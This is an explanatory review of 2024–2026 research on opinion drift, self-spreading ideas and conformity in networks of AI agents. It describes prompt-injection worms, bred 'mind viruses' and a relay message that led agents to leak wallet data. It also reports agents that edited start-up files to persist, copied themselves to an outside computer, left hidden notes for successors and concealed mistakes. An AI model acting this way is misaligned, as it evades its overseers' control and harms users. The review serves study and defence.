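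Adding statements the agent had agreed with before the game, such as that it is important to treat others with kindness, worked better. Llama's agreeableness then fell by only 6 points. But the researchers took these statements from the same question bank they used to score the agents, so they may have given the agent some of the answers. Both results are what we would expect if the agent's answers depended mainly on the character suggested by the most recent text.

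### Agents with a tedious job

Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026) found in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* that agents can drift without a persuader or a game. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, telling each agent that it was Worker C in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document.

For half the agents, the manager accepted work quickly and gave clear comments. It made the other half revise adequate work five or six times, saying only that the work still didn't fully meet the requirements. The researchers also varied the manager's tone, whether pay was equal (in one version a coin toss decided it), and whether the agents heard that poor performers might be shut down and replaced. Each agent then rated political statements on a scale from 1 to 7 and wrote tweets and opinion pieces about its experience.

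Agents that had done the tedious work were more critical of the system, and the effect was largest for the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution and trade unions, but the other two models did not. In the tweets and opinion pieces, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were among the words that best distinguished the overworked agents from the rest. Neither pay nor the manager's manners made a big difference.

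The threat of replacement did not stand out either, though in the AE Studio test a similar threat made agents more likely to run the forum's script. The tasks and models were different, but the contrast suggests that an agent's opinions and conduct may change for different reasons.

The shifts were small, at 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. Hall, Imas and Nguyen argue that they are more impressive when measured by Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary. For Sonnet, d was 0.6 in size, which researchers usually call a medium to large effect. But d also rises when the answers vary less, and copies of one model may well give very similar answers. If the standard deviation is only half a point, a shift of 0.3 points gives a d of 0.6.

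A shift of that size needn't leave an agent with extreme views. An agent that moves from 3.0 to 3.3 on radical restructuring still disagrees with it overall, but slightly less strongly. Headlines such as ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* greatly overstate the change.

The agents may also have guessed what the economists were looking for. Pointless revisions followed by questions about trade unions look a lot like an experiment on exploitation, and Hall, Imas and Nguyen saw clear signs in the agents' writing that some knew they were being studied. They didn't test whether overworked agents do worse work or sabotage it, leaving that for later. So the study measures the agents' statements, though their calls to organise may hint at a willingness to act.

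The most worrying result comes from a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, in which the researchers asked agents to leave a note for a future copy of themselves, then gave these notes to new agents with an easy job. The notes rarely mentioned politics, so an owner who checked them for political slogans would have found almost nothing to remove. They usually described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". On average, the new agents expressed more critical views if their notes came from overworked predecessors.

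### Does an agent that talks like a radical believe it?

Hall, Imas and Nguyen suggest that the tedious work led the models to adopt the persona of someone who does such work. They don't claim that their agents have genuine political convictions. A reader who commented on Imas's post of the study went further, arguing that the model recognises and completes a familiar pattern, the frustrated worker with a bad boss, without any drift in its preferences.

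*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), which places extremist agents in a population, contrasts agents built on language models with those in older computer simulations. Each of the older agents stores its opinion as a number, and a rule updates the number after each encounter. Agents built on language models store no such number, and their answers depend on whatever is in the context at the time. It is therefore hard to say what a belief would be in such an agent other than the answers it gives, and looking inside the agent for a stored opinion is unlikely to settle what it believes.

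We judge whether a person really holds a belief by whether it lasts, survives an argument, and guides what they do when nobody is asking about it. The same tests make sense for agents. Most of the radical agents haven't been tested this way so far, because researchers usually questioned them only straight after the experience that caused the change.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' self-reports with their ordinary behaviour in tasks such as a risky card game. When a model had stated a specific intention earlier in the same conversation, the correlation with its behaviour averaged 0.40 across three of the four tasks (1 would be a perfect match and 0 none), which is about as good as for people. Broad personality questionnaires predicted almost nothing in the same tasks.

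There were large exceptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to do the opposite of what it had said. Across separate conversations, the link between what models said and what they did mostly weakened, and it collapsed for giving in to other people's opinions. Assigning a persona made a model's answers more consistent from one conversation to the next, but didn't bring its behaviour into line with them.

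The target's answer about whether it would join a violent protest may be a fair guide to what it would do next, because the question was about a specific act and the target answered with the whole conversation still in its context. A psychopathy score is closer to the broad traits that predicted nothing in these findings. There is little reason to expect either result to hold in a new conversation.

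Better questionnaires may not help much. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about behaviours particular to language models, such as refusing harmless requests. The average correlation between the models' answers and people's ratings of their behaviour was only 0.09. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch even when researchers built the test situations directly from the questionnaire's statements, and *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found only modest agreement in some of the biggest models it covered. None of these studies examined extremism, where safety training might further widen the gap between what models say and what they do.

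### When the difference matters

An agent's immediate actions hardly depend on whether its extreme views are sincere, because its actions, like its sentences, continue the text in its context. If that text portrays the agent as a zealot and the agent has an e-mail account, it may send a threatening e-mail, which is just as bad for the recipient even if the agent was playing a role.

Whether a view is sincere, meaning that it lasts and guides action, matters more for what happens later and for what the owner should do. If the radicalism depends on the conversation, deleting the conversation removes it. If the agent has written it into its notes, the owner has to clean those too, and the follow-up to the overwork study suggests that the harmful lines may not look political. Neither step would work if the view had come from training, though these experiments did not change the models' weights.

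An owner who wants to know whether an agent has changed will probably ask it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested how well this would work. They had pairs of models argue about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer unsafe requests. Before and after the arguments, they recorded which side each model took when asked and which side its actions, such as its choice of tools, implied. For a model that says it supports veganism, the matching action would be to book a vegan restaurant.

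After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 55 per cent of cases and its behaviour in 41 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behaviour more often than its stated view, in 40 per cent of cases compared with 25 per cent. An owner who only asked the Claude agent about its views would have underestimated how much it had changed.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring action, but in some trials the researchers only asked the model what it would do, which measures willingness. The percentages count changes of side rather than moves towards an extreme, and a model may occasionally change its answer without any persuasion. The rate of behavioural change was much the same whichever persuasion technique the other model used, as one would expect if part of it were noise.

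Noise would not explain why the rate grew as the conversations got longer. Over two to ten rounds of one-sided persuasion, stated views changed early and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing. An owner who questioned the agent after a few rounds and again at the end might get similar answers and wrongly conclude that the agent had stopped changing.

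## Ideas that make agents pass them on

A mind virus is an idea or goal that leads any agent that adopts it to pass it on to other agents. If a radicalised agent has already passed the change on, cleaning up that agent's conversation and notes is not enough.

For example, a buyer's agent might read that bicycles listed without a serial number are stolen, and that every agent should warn the others it meets. The idea then spreads in four steps.

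1. The buyer's agent reads the claim in a message, so the claim enters its context.
2. It adopts the claim and stops bidding on such bicycles.
3. It writes the claim, and the request to spread it, in a message to another agent, in a shared file or in its own memory.
4. Another agent reads the text, or the same agent reads its notes in a later session, and the cycle starts again.

The third step separates a mind virus from an ordinary false belief. The idea can be true and harmless, such as a useful safety tip. It could also be a way of cheating, like one that has spread among Google DeepMind's agents.

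### Prompts that copy themselves

Early versions of such ideas spread by copying and did not need to persuade anyone. Cohen and colleagues made an AI worm that spread from one user's assistant to another's, for instance by e-mail. Lee and Tiwari (2024) then extended the idea to groups of agents in *Prompt Infection*, using a prompt injection containing an instruction to repeat the whole text to the next agent.

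One test simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with the prompt given to one agent. The prompt reached all 10 agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average, and all 50 in the largest after about 11 turns. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of carriers can at most double each turn. Reaching 50 agents would then take at least six turns, so the prompt spread at more than half the maximum speed.

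Growth was fast at first and slowed as carriers increasingly met other carriers. This pattern is called logistic growth:

dI/dt = rI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of carriers, N is the size of the town and r is the early growth rate. When I is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When I approaches N, growth stops.

The prompt's spread depended on memory, because each agent recalled only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. When the prompt could not raise its own importance score, the number of agents carrying it soon fell to zero.

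GPT-4o was better than the older GPT-3.5 at recognising and ignoring the prompt. But once it had accepted the prompt, it copied the text more accurately and carried out the orders more reliably. Both models are now obsolete, and the prompt in the towns replaced the agents' original instructions outright, so the speeds are weak evidence about today's agents.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For an idea, R is the average number of new adopters per adopter. If each adopter passes the idea to c agents that haven't seen it, and each of those agents adopts it with probability p, then R = cp.

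If each adopter has five contacts, and each contact has a 10 per cent chance of adopting the idea, then R, the average number of new adopters per adopter, is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. One adopter leads on average to 0.5 more, then 0.25, then 0.125. Including the first agent, the average total is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 adopters, and the idea dies out. With a 30 per cent chance, R = 1.5, and each generation is on average 1.5 times as large as the last.

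This growth ends when adopters run out of new agents to convert. Let z be the share of the population that has adopted the idea by then. In a large, well-mixed population, where every agent is equally likely to meet every other, each agent receives on average Rz messages that would convert it. If these arrive at random, the chance of receiving none is exp(−Rz). The agents that receive none are the ones that never adopt the idea, and their share is 1 − z, so

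z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

For R = 1.5, the solution is z ≈ 0.58, so an idea that takes off reaches about 58 per cent of the population. For R = 0.5, the only solution is z = 0. Tripling the chance of adoption can therefore take an idea from converting one more agent to converting more than half the population.

Populations of agents break several of the model's assumptions. They are not well mixed, so an agent's position in the network can matter a great deal. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), errors from central agents spread faster and further than errors from agents at the edge, which often stayed there. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) reports that a biased agent at the centre of a star-shaped network had far more influence than one at its edge.

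More contacts may slow the spread of an idea, even though each extra contact raises R in the formula. In *Corrupting Ties*, dense networks limited the spread of bias, perhaps because an agent with many neighbours also hears from many unbiased ones.

The model also assumes that agents decide independently whether to adopt an idea, but copies of one AI model often make the same choice. Suppose that each adopter contacts five new agents in a very large population, and each of them has a 30 per cent chance of adopting the idea. If they decide independently, an idea that starts with one agent dies out about one time in three. If all five always make the same choice, it dies out about four times in five. R is 1.5 in both cases, so this average can't distinguish an idea that usually spreads from one that usually dies out but occasionally sweeps through a population.

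Finally, agents can lose an idea when their context is wiped, and they can change it each time they retell it. R is still useful, but researchers have to measure it over several steps and check what is spreading.

### Breeding ideas that spread

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) did this with ideas that spread by persuasion in ordinary messages. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two were in its fellowship programme.

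It is hard to guess what makes an idea spread, so researchers searched for such ideas by trial and error. A language model, Kimi K2.5, wrote a set of instructions that each gave an agent a belief and an urge to share it. The researchers tested how well each idea spread, and Kimi used the scores to write variations. They repeated this until they had ideas that spread well.

The first test of these ideas used a team of six programming agents that shared a workspace and took tasks from a common queue. One agent began with the belief being tested and could only send messages. Two of the four beliefs, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were benign. The other two were that one country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate humans.

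At the end, the researchers warned the agents that their contexts would be wiped and gave them one last chance to write in their memory files. Another model scored each file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as an adopter only if its file scored 3, meaning that it clearly argued for the belief.

The benign beliefs spread on nearly all the models. The belief in AI supremacy spread on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

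In one run with the whale belief, Haiku agents began writing software to translate whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no e-mail. The belief in AI supremacy led Gemini agents to drop their tasks, write manifestos and edit start-up files to make their changes last. In one of 20 trials, an agent also sent requests to the cloud system it was running on. Truly harmful actions were rare, but agents often talked about converting or "purging" other agents, even in conversations between agents that had started without the belief.

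The beliefs spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass them on to the rest. Much of the spread in the fully connected team therefore came from the first agent persistently promoting them, rather than from converts persuading others.

### A chain of short meetings

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested longer chains by having agents meet in pairs, exchange messages and then lose their contexts, keeping only their files. One of these was a persona file, which the software inserts into the agent's standing instructions at the start of every session, as OpenClaw does.

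The researchers ran the same number of meetings at each step, always between an adopter from the previous step and a new agent. The share of new agents that adopted the idea gives an estimate of p. The number of adopters will tend to grow if each adopter meets more than 1/p new agents, which is equivalent to R > 1.

Beliefs bred for this setting could travel ten steps, which is good evidence that a change in one agent can spread to others that never dealt with that agent. But the beliefs often changed on the way. A call for AI rights became a vaguer promise that each mind would treat the next as real. A message about agents' dependence on American technology ended up as a note about the type of computer they ran on.

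The altered ideas spread just as well as the originals. An idea can lose its harmful content and still spread, so counting adopters overstates how far the original belief has spread. Breeding eventually favoured versions that got agents to copy text word for word, as Lee and Tiwari's prompt had done.

The researchers also bred ideas that led agents to do something specific, from writing an advert for a cryptocurrency to deleting files. On Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, these spread at a fairly steady rate from step to step. Agents that had written the idea into their persona file converted the next agent in 55 per cent of meetings, compared with 17 per cent for agents that had stored it in another file. At those rates, each adopter would have to meet about two new agents for an idea in the persona file to grow (1/0.55 ≈ 1.8), and about six for an idea in another file (1/0.17 ≈ 5.9).

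Most of this gap came from how often the carriers tried to pass the idea on, rather than how often new agents adopted it. Carriers with the idea in their persona file tried in about 77 per cent of meetings, and about 71 per cent of those attempts succeeded. The other carriers tried in only 32 per cent of meetings, and just over half of those attempts succeeded. An agent that doesn't see the idea when it starts up usually doesn't mention it.

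### Which agents resist, and what a warning does

Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the ideas that called for an action. Even when the researchers put such an idea in its persona file, the model refused to spread it, deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, so more capable models aren't necessarily safer.

Agents with an empty persona file were the most susceptible to the ideas. Agents with tasks to do spread them less, mainly because they got distracted and forgot to mention them. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious of messages, and spread fell sharply.

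The most effective measure was a short paragraph in the agent's standing instructions that described mind viruses as self-spreading patterns of thought. It stopped the spread almost entirely, even when the researchers tried to breed new ideas that would overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the agent carrying the idea to remove it from its files.

This warning is more specific than a general one that sources may lie, because it is about a feature few honest messages have, a demand that the reader copy them and pass them on. It may still lead agents to distrust genuine security alerts, whose writers also ask readers to spread the word.

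Not every agent would need the warning. If a share v of a well-mixed population is immune, R falls to R(1 − v), which is below 1 when

v > 1 − 1/R

If each agent that adopts an idea leads an average of 1.5 others to adopt it (R = 1.5), protecting just over a third of the agents would be enough to keep it from spreading widely. With five contacts per agent and a 55 per cent chance that each contact adopts the idea, R is 2.75, and the share rises to about 64 per cent. In a network with a few central agents, it would make sense to protect those first.

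Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. Breeding one takes a lot of resources, and the result may not work on other models. An attacker also has easier options, such as flooding a forum with automated posts. Developers' efforts to stop models from obeying harmful requests also help against harmful mind viruses. The researchers failed to breed ideas that would spread through a copy of the forum Moltbook, partly because unrelated posts diluted the message. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempted mind viruses, but none had spread very successfully.

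The danger from ideas that make agents pass them on will probably grow as companies use more specialised agents, some of which an outsider can reach only through other agents. Such an idea would also be hard to remove from a network, because an owner would have to simultaneously reset most of the agents carrying it to stop it from coming back.

This assessment seems fair for now, though it is based on a simple breeding method and on ideas tuned mainly to two models. A determined attacker might succeed where the researchers failed. But their agents mostly had no task when activated and a partner ready to talk, which made it easier for ideas to spread than it would be in most workplaces.

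The bred ideas also had a peculiar style, full of resonance, echoes, nodes and science fiction. Kimi's first drafts contained most of these themes about as often as the most successful versions did, so the themes came largely from Kimi rather than from selection. Harmful ideas spread less well on average without this language, but some ideas did well without it. An owner could search agents' messages for such language, but harmful ideas could still be spreading even if none turned up.

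### A bias that no message mentions

A search would find even less if the messages never mentioned the idea. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) relied on the fact that a language model told to love a certain number may also come to prefer something unrelated. For example, telling Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to love the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

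The researchers placed six agents in a row, told the first to love a number such as 613, and asked it to spread this love. Each agent then wrote to the next. The researchers discarded the conversations that mentioned the animal, which made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

With the most effective number, the first agent named the lion 1,386 times as often as a model that had taken part in no conversation, and the sixth agent named it 9.4 times as often. These multiples are large partly because the model without a conversation rarely named the lion. The first agent can't have named it in more than 100 per cent of its answers, so that model's rate was at most 1/1,386, or about 0.07 per cent. The sixth agent therefore named the lion in less than 0.7 per cent of its answers.

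Talking about any number also changed the answers, so the fairer comparison is with conversations about random numbers. Compared with those, the ten selected numbers raised the rate for lions about twentyfold on average for the first agent, but only twofold for the sixth. Across the ten animals tested, the researchers could still detect an effect at the sixth agent for only three. The bias persisted but weakened from agent to agent, whereas the bred ideas that called for an action kept spreading at a steady rate.

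Weckbecker and colleagues also tested whether a bias towards false answers could spread. They picked the numbers that made the model most and least accurate on a quiz about common misconceptions, and ran conversations between three agents. The third agent averaged 73.8 per cent with the "deceitful" numbers and 74.2 per cent with the "truthful" ones, compared with 78.7 per cent for the model without any conversation. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the conversation itself. The 0.4-point difference between the two kinds of number is statistically significant but weak evidence for the "viral misalignment" in the paper's original title. The version of *Thought Virus* at the machine-learning conference ICML has the more modest subtitle "Spreading Subliminal Biases in Multi-Agent Systems".

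The hidden link also depends on the model, so an agent on a different model might pass on the love of 613 without gaining any interest in lions. In a related effect, a model can pick up a preference during training from another model's seemingly unrelated output. This effect also varies by model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method, which gives the first model its preference through a prompt, transferred the preference meaningfully in only one of four models.

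### Goals inherited through memory

An agent can influence a successor it never talks to. Notes left by overworked agents slightly changed their successors' opinions. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, October 2026) showed that notes can also change what a successor does.

Each of their tests has two sessions. In the first, an agent has a goal that its owner would reject, but lacks the tool, permission or opportunity to act on it. In the second, a new agent with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task reads the first agent's memory, and this time the action is possible. The researchers counted a run as successful only if the first agent wrote down the goal and the second carried it out.

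In one scenario, a bank customer's payments look suspicious because the customer has just moved house. The file shows that the customer is innocent, and the rules call for an investigation. The harmful action is to freeze the account and report the customer to a fraud database that many banks use. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in seven of eight runs when the first agent had a harmful goal, and in none of eight runs when the first agent had no such goal.

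Current models don't generally have such goals, so the researchers supplied them in the first agent's instructions. When the instructions stated the goal, the second agent carried it out in 58 per cent of runs. When the instructions described only what the first agent valued, without telling it to act or write anything down, the rate was 18 per cent. Both figures cover 20 scenarios and ten models. Filters blocked most of the scenarios for an eleventh model, Claude Fable 5, so Das and colleagues left it out of the averages.

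The 58 per cent figure partly measures obedience, because the instructions could hint that later sessions should pursue the goal. The 18 per cent figure is more worrying, because the first agent had to work out what to do and how to get it done later. That figure ranged from 4 per cent for Mistral Medium to 62 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model and scenario, the researchers ran an automatic search for instructions that would produce the behaviour, so the rates show what can happen under favourable conditions, not how often it happens in ordinary use.

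Some notes remained effective for a long time. In ten tests, the researchers inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. The memory grew substantially in eight of these tests, and in five of those eight the later agent still acted on the note at close to the maximum rate after all 100 sessions. The effect faded in the other three, which had the most harmful goals. In two of those three, an intervening session had marked the note as suspicious or malicious.

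The notes also passed from weaker models to stronger ones, so a model that seldom writes such notes may still follow them. In a scenario where an agent could copy itself to an outside computer, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in five of eight runs when the weaker GPT-5 Mini had written the note, but in only one of eight when another instance of the same model had written it.

Removing the memory tool and checking notes before saving them both reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it. The warning that worked against mind viruses may not help much here, because a note about a fraud case contains no instruction to spread it, and agents have good reason to trust their own records.

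For the same reason, an inherited goal isn't necessarily a mind virus. The second agent may act on the goal without passing it to anyone, in which case R is zero. But every agent that uses the memory will read the note, so the harm can grow with the number of readers even if none of them passes it on. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has raised a related concern about values that spread among agents.

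Agents have also left such notes outside this experiment. Das and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that an early version of Claude left hidden notes for future instances of itself. They also cite OpenAI's reports that models added unauthorised instructions, including instructions to conceal mistakes, to the summaries they wrote to replace a long context.

### A message that went round a network

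Most of these agents ran in small environments that researchers had built for the purpose. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) instead describes tests on an internal platform that was already running. The platform had more than 100 agents, each acting for a person and running on models from GPT-4o to variants of GPT-5. The agents had spent weeks posting in forums, sending messages and trading, and had built up reputations.

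In one test, the researchers sent a single message to one agent and presented it as a relay game. The message asked the agent to send back private data from its owner's digital wallet and forward the message to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group received the message and disclosed the data. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The owners had to pay for more than 100 model calls.

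Each agent forwarded the message to one other, so its reproduction number (R) was 1, and it could keep spreading, but only to one agent at a time. All six agents complied, but six is a small sample, and the researchers don't say how other versions of the message did.

A false accusation spread further. The researchers got one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few more to support the claim. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of these agents invented further evidence. Over a third of the comments came from the agent that wrote the post. Unlike the bias in the row of six agents, the accusation grew stronger as it spread, because each new comment gave other agents an apparent reason to believe it.

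Good habits spread on the platform as well. A few agents began to warn others about suspicious messages, although nobody had told them to. One wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Some new agents picked up these habits before anyone had attacked them.

Microsoft Research gives no figures for how much these habits helped, and there was no comparable network without the manifesto. Agents may have refused partly because they had seen similar attacks before. Still, the wording they borrowed from the post suggests that they learnt from it, and the example shows that a defence can spread in the same way as an attack.

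### Conditions that favour spread

Of the things that help an idea spread between agents, lasting memory has the strongest evidence. In Lee and Tiwari's towns, the prompt died out when agents stopped recalling it. In the chain of short meetings, most agents carrying the idea did not mention it unless it was in their standing instructions. The most important factor seems to be whether the software shows the agent the idea again at the start of each session, since an agent may never reopen an ordinary file.

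Shared files probably help too, because one agent can reach many others without contacting any of them, and the text remains after its author has gone. But they aren't necessary, since ideas spread through messages alone in the chain of short meetings, where each agent had its own computer. None of these experiments compared the same team with and without shared files, so it is hard to say how much the files add.

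Papadopoulos and colleagues varied trust in peers directly, so its role is clearer. Describing the same meeting as social media reduced the spread, and the short warning nearly stopped it.

Similarity between models matters more for some ideas than for others. The link between 613 and lions exists only in particular models, so a mixed team should stop it quickly. Ideas in plain language move between models more easily. Those bred on Haiku usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash as well, and GPT-5.6 Sol acted on GPT-5 Mini's notes. A mixture of models protects a network from such ideas only if some of the models refuse to pass them on. A company that runs all its agents on one model is taking a bigger gamble. An idea may not spread if that model is Sonnet 4.6, but if the model is susceptible, all the company's agents are too.

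## Conformity, persistent minorities and tipping points

An idea that agents pass on has to be convincing to each agent it reaches. But a group can also change its position without any member hearing an argument, if each member responds to how many others have already changed theirs.

### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person does. His best-known example was a riot, but the model also fits AI agents deciding whether to break a rule.

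Suppose that each of 100 agents breaks a rule once a certain number of others have done so, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The agent with a threshold of 0 breaks the rule first. The agent with a threshold of 1 follows, and those two are enough for the agent with a threshold of 2. If F(n) is the number of agents whose threshold is n or lower, then n rule-breakers at one step become F(n) at the next, and the process stops when F(n) = n. Here F(n) = n + 1 until everyone has joined, so all 100 agents end up breaking the rule.

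If one threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first agent still breaks the rule, but no agent is willing to be second. F(1) is now 1, so the count stays at one.

The two groups are almost the same, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51. A developer who tested each agent alone would get identical results for both groups, because in each group one agent breaks the rule unprompted and 99 don't. Someone who saw only the outcomes would probably conclude that the first group was lawless and the second well behaved.

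Language models' behaviour is partly random, and they have no fixed threshold for joining in, so researchers measure how an agent's probability of joining in depends on how many others already have.

### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured conformity using a choice between two arbitrary options. They gave each agent one option at random, then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Nobody rewarded them for agreeing or told them to follow the majority, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

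Most models leaned towards the more popular option anyway. Let m be the lead of the first option, (N₊ − N₋)/N, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of agents on each side and N is the size of the group. An even split gives m = 0 and full agreement gives 1 or −1. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option is close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is what the researchers call the majority force. At β = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either option. The larger β is, the more closely the agent follows the majority.

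For example, if 60 of 100 agents hold the first option, m = 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent chooses that option with probability 0.69. This is more than the option's current share of 0.60, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the probability is only 0.55, so the majority tends to shrink. The threshold is β = 1. Above it, a lead that arose by chance tends to grow, and the group can come to favour an option that no member had any reason to prefer.

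Complete agreement among N agents takes a stronger force, roughly half the natural logarithm of N, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Agreement becomes very unlikely above an estimated 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

The headline figure of 1,000 agents is weakly supported. In the preprint, GPT-4 Turbo had only one run at that size, and the claim for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose limit may be higher, comes from the strength of its majority force at 1,000 agents. Both models are also old. The pattern across models is better supported, and it suggests that more capable models follow the majority more closely.

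### When the majority outweighs the model's own leaning

Agreement on a meaningless label harms nobody. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used the same procedure for questions on which models do have leanings. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political, usually in groups of 50 agents. The formula needed one more number, h, for the model's own bias towards the first opinion:

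P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

An agent with β = 2 and h = 0.1 leans slightly towards opinion A. It chooses A about 60 per cent of the time when the others are evenly divided, but less than 3 per cent of the time when they all support B. A large group of such agents that starts out supporting B will settle with over 96 per cent of its members supporting B, although each leans towards A.

With a stronger bias of h = 0.4, the agent still chooses A only about 8 per cent of the time against a unanimous group. But each agent that switches makes the next switch more likely, and the group works its way back to A. The theory gives the boundary between the two cases. A group can get stuck on the opinion it leans against if β is above 1 and the size of h is less than

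√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this comes to about 0.27.

Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents behaved as the theory predicts. From an even start, they always came to prefer "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". When 70 per cent of the agents started with "biological sex classification", some runs ended on each side, and when 90 per cent did, nearly all runs ended with that opinion. Between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups always settled on "renewable energy", whatever the starting split. Gemma 3 27B groups could get stuck on the opinion they didn't favour from an even start in over 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 per cent for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 Mini.

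De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment. The term covers any group that ends up on the opposite side from the one it would choose after an even start, even if the choice is harmless. Their list of choices includes pizza or pasta, so a group stuck on pizza that would otherwise have chosen pasta would count. The agents also did not have to act on their opinions.

The set-up also made conformity easy. An agent saw a list of names and opinions with no arguments, did not know what it had chosen before, and had to pick a side. An agent with notes on its own reasons would probably be harder to move. Still, the S-shaped curve appeared with all five prompt wordings tested, so it doesn't depend on one particular phrase.

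The effect of group size is less clear. In the 1,000-agent study, the majority force weakened in larger groups. In the later work, it held steady or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while the models' own biases weakened. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used a simple coordination game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* and found that the effect of size is non-linear and differs between models. They also found that interaction can amplify or override agents' existing biases and create biases that the individual agents lack. Results from a test on 50 agents may therefore not hold for 5,000.

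### What happens when the push ends

A persistent minority is a small group of agents that never change their position but keep influencing others. Flint and Aiello (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, define the critical mass as the smallest share of adversarial agents that can overturn a group's settled choice by competing with it directly.

De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents to groups of 50 Gemma agents and later removed them. On the question about gender, 35 stubborn agents moved the group to the opinion it leaned against, and it stayed there after they were removed. On energy, the group went back to renewables once the stubborn supporters of non-renewable sources were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

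Whether a group recovers therefore depends on how strong its own bias is compared with its majority force. A group that doesn't recover keeps the opinion the intruders pushed it towards, even though no agent remembers the intruders, because each agent responds to the others' current opinions. Physicists call this hysteresis. A magnet, for example, can stay magnetised after the outside field has gone.

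A group of agents could stay stuck on the wrong opinion even after its owner has removed every intruder, tested the remaining agents one by one and found nothing wrong. The same theory suggests that the owner could correct this by pushing the group in the opposite direction for a while, or by hiding the agents' opinions from one another until each has chosen again.

The 35 stubborn agents made up 41 per cent of the enlarged group, a large minority. For agents with β = 2 and no bias, the theory puts the tipping point at about one stubborn agent for every five ordinary ones. De Marzo and colleagues report that for some questions fewer than one for every ten is enough.

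Agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more often can also seem bigger than it is. If 10 agents on a forum of 100 hold the minority view and each posts nine times as often as the others, they write half the posts. An agent that judges opinion by counting posts would think the forum evenly split.

### Five extremists among 104 agents

Arguments might make a persistent minority more influential, or give the others something to object to. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* studied a minority that could argue, in a network of 104 agents with about six neighbours each. Five of the agents were instructed to hold extreme views, recruit others and always give the same answers to a questionnaire. In an election scenario, agents used the questionnaire to rate, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to do things such as share an unverified claim of electoral fraud.

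The table shows how far the average answer moved towards the extremists' answers.

| Model | Shift among all 104 agents (points) | Shift among the 99 ordinary agents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.89 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.86 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

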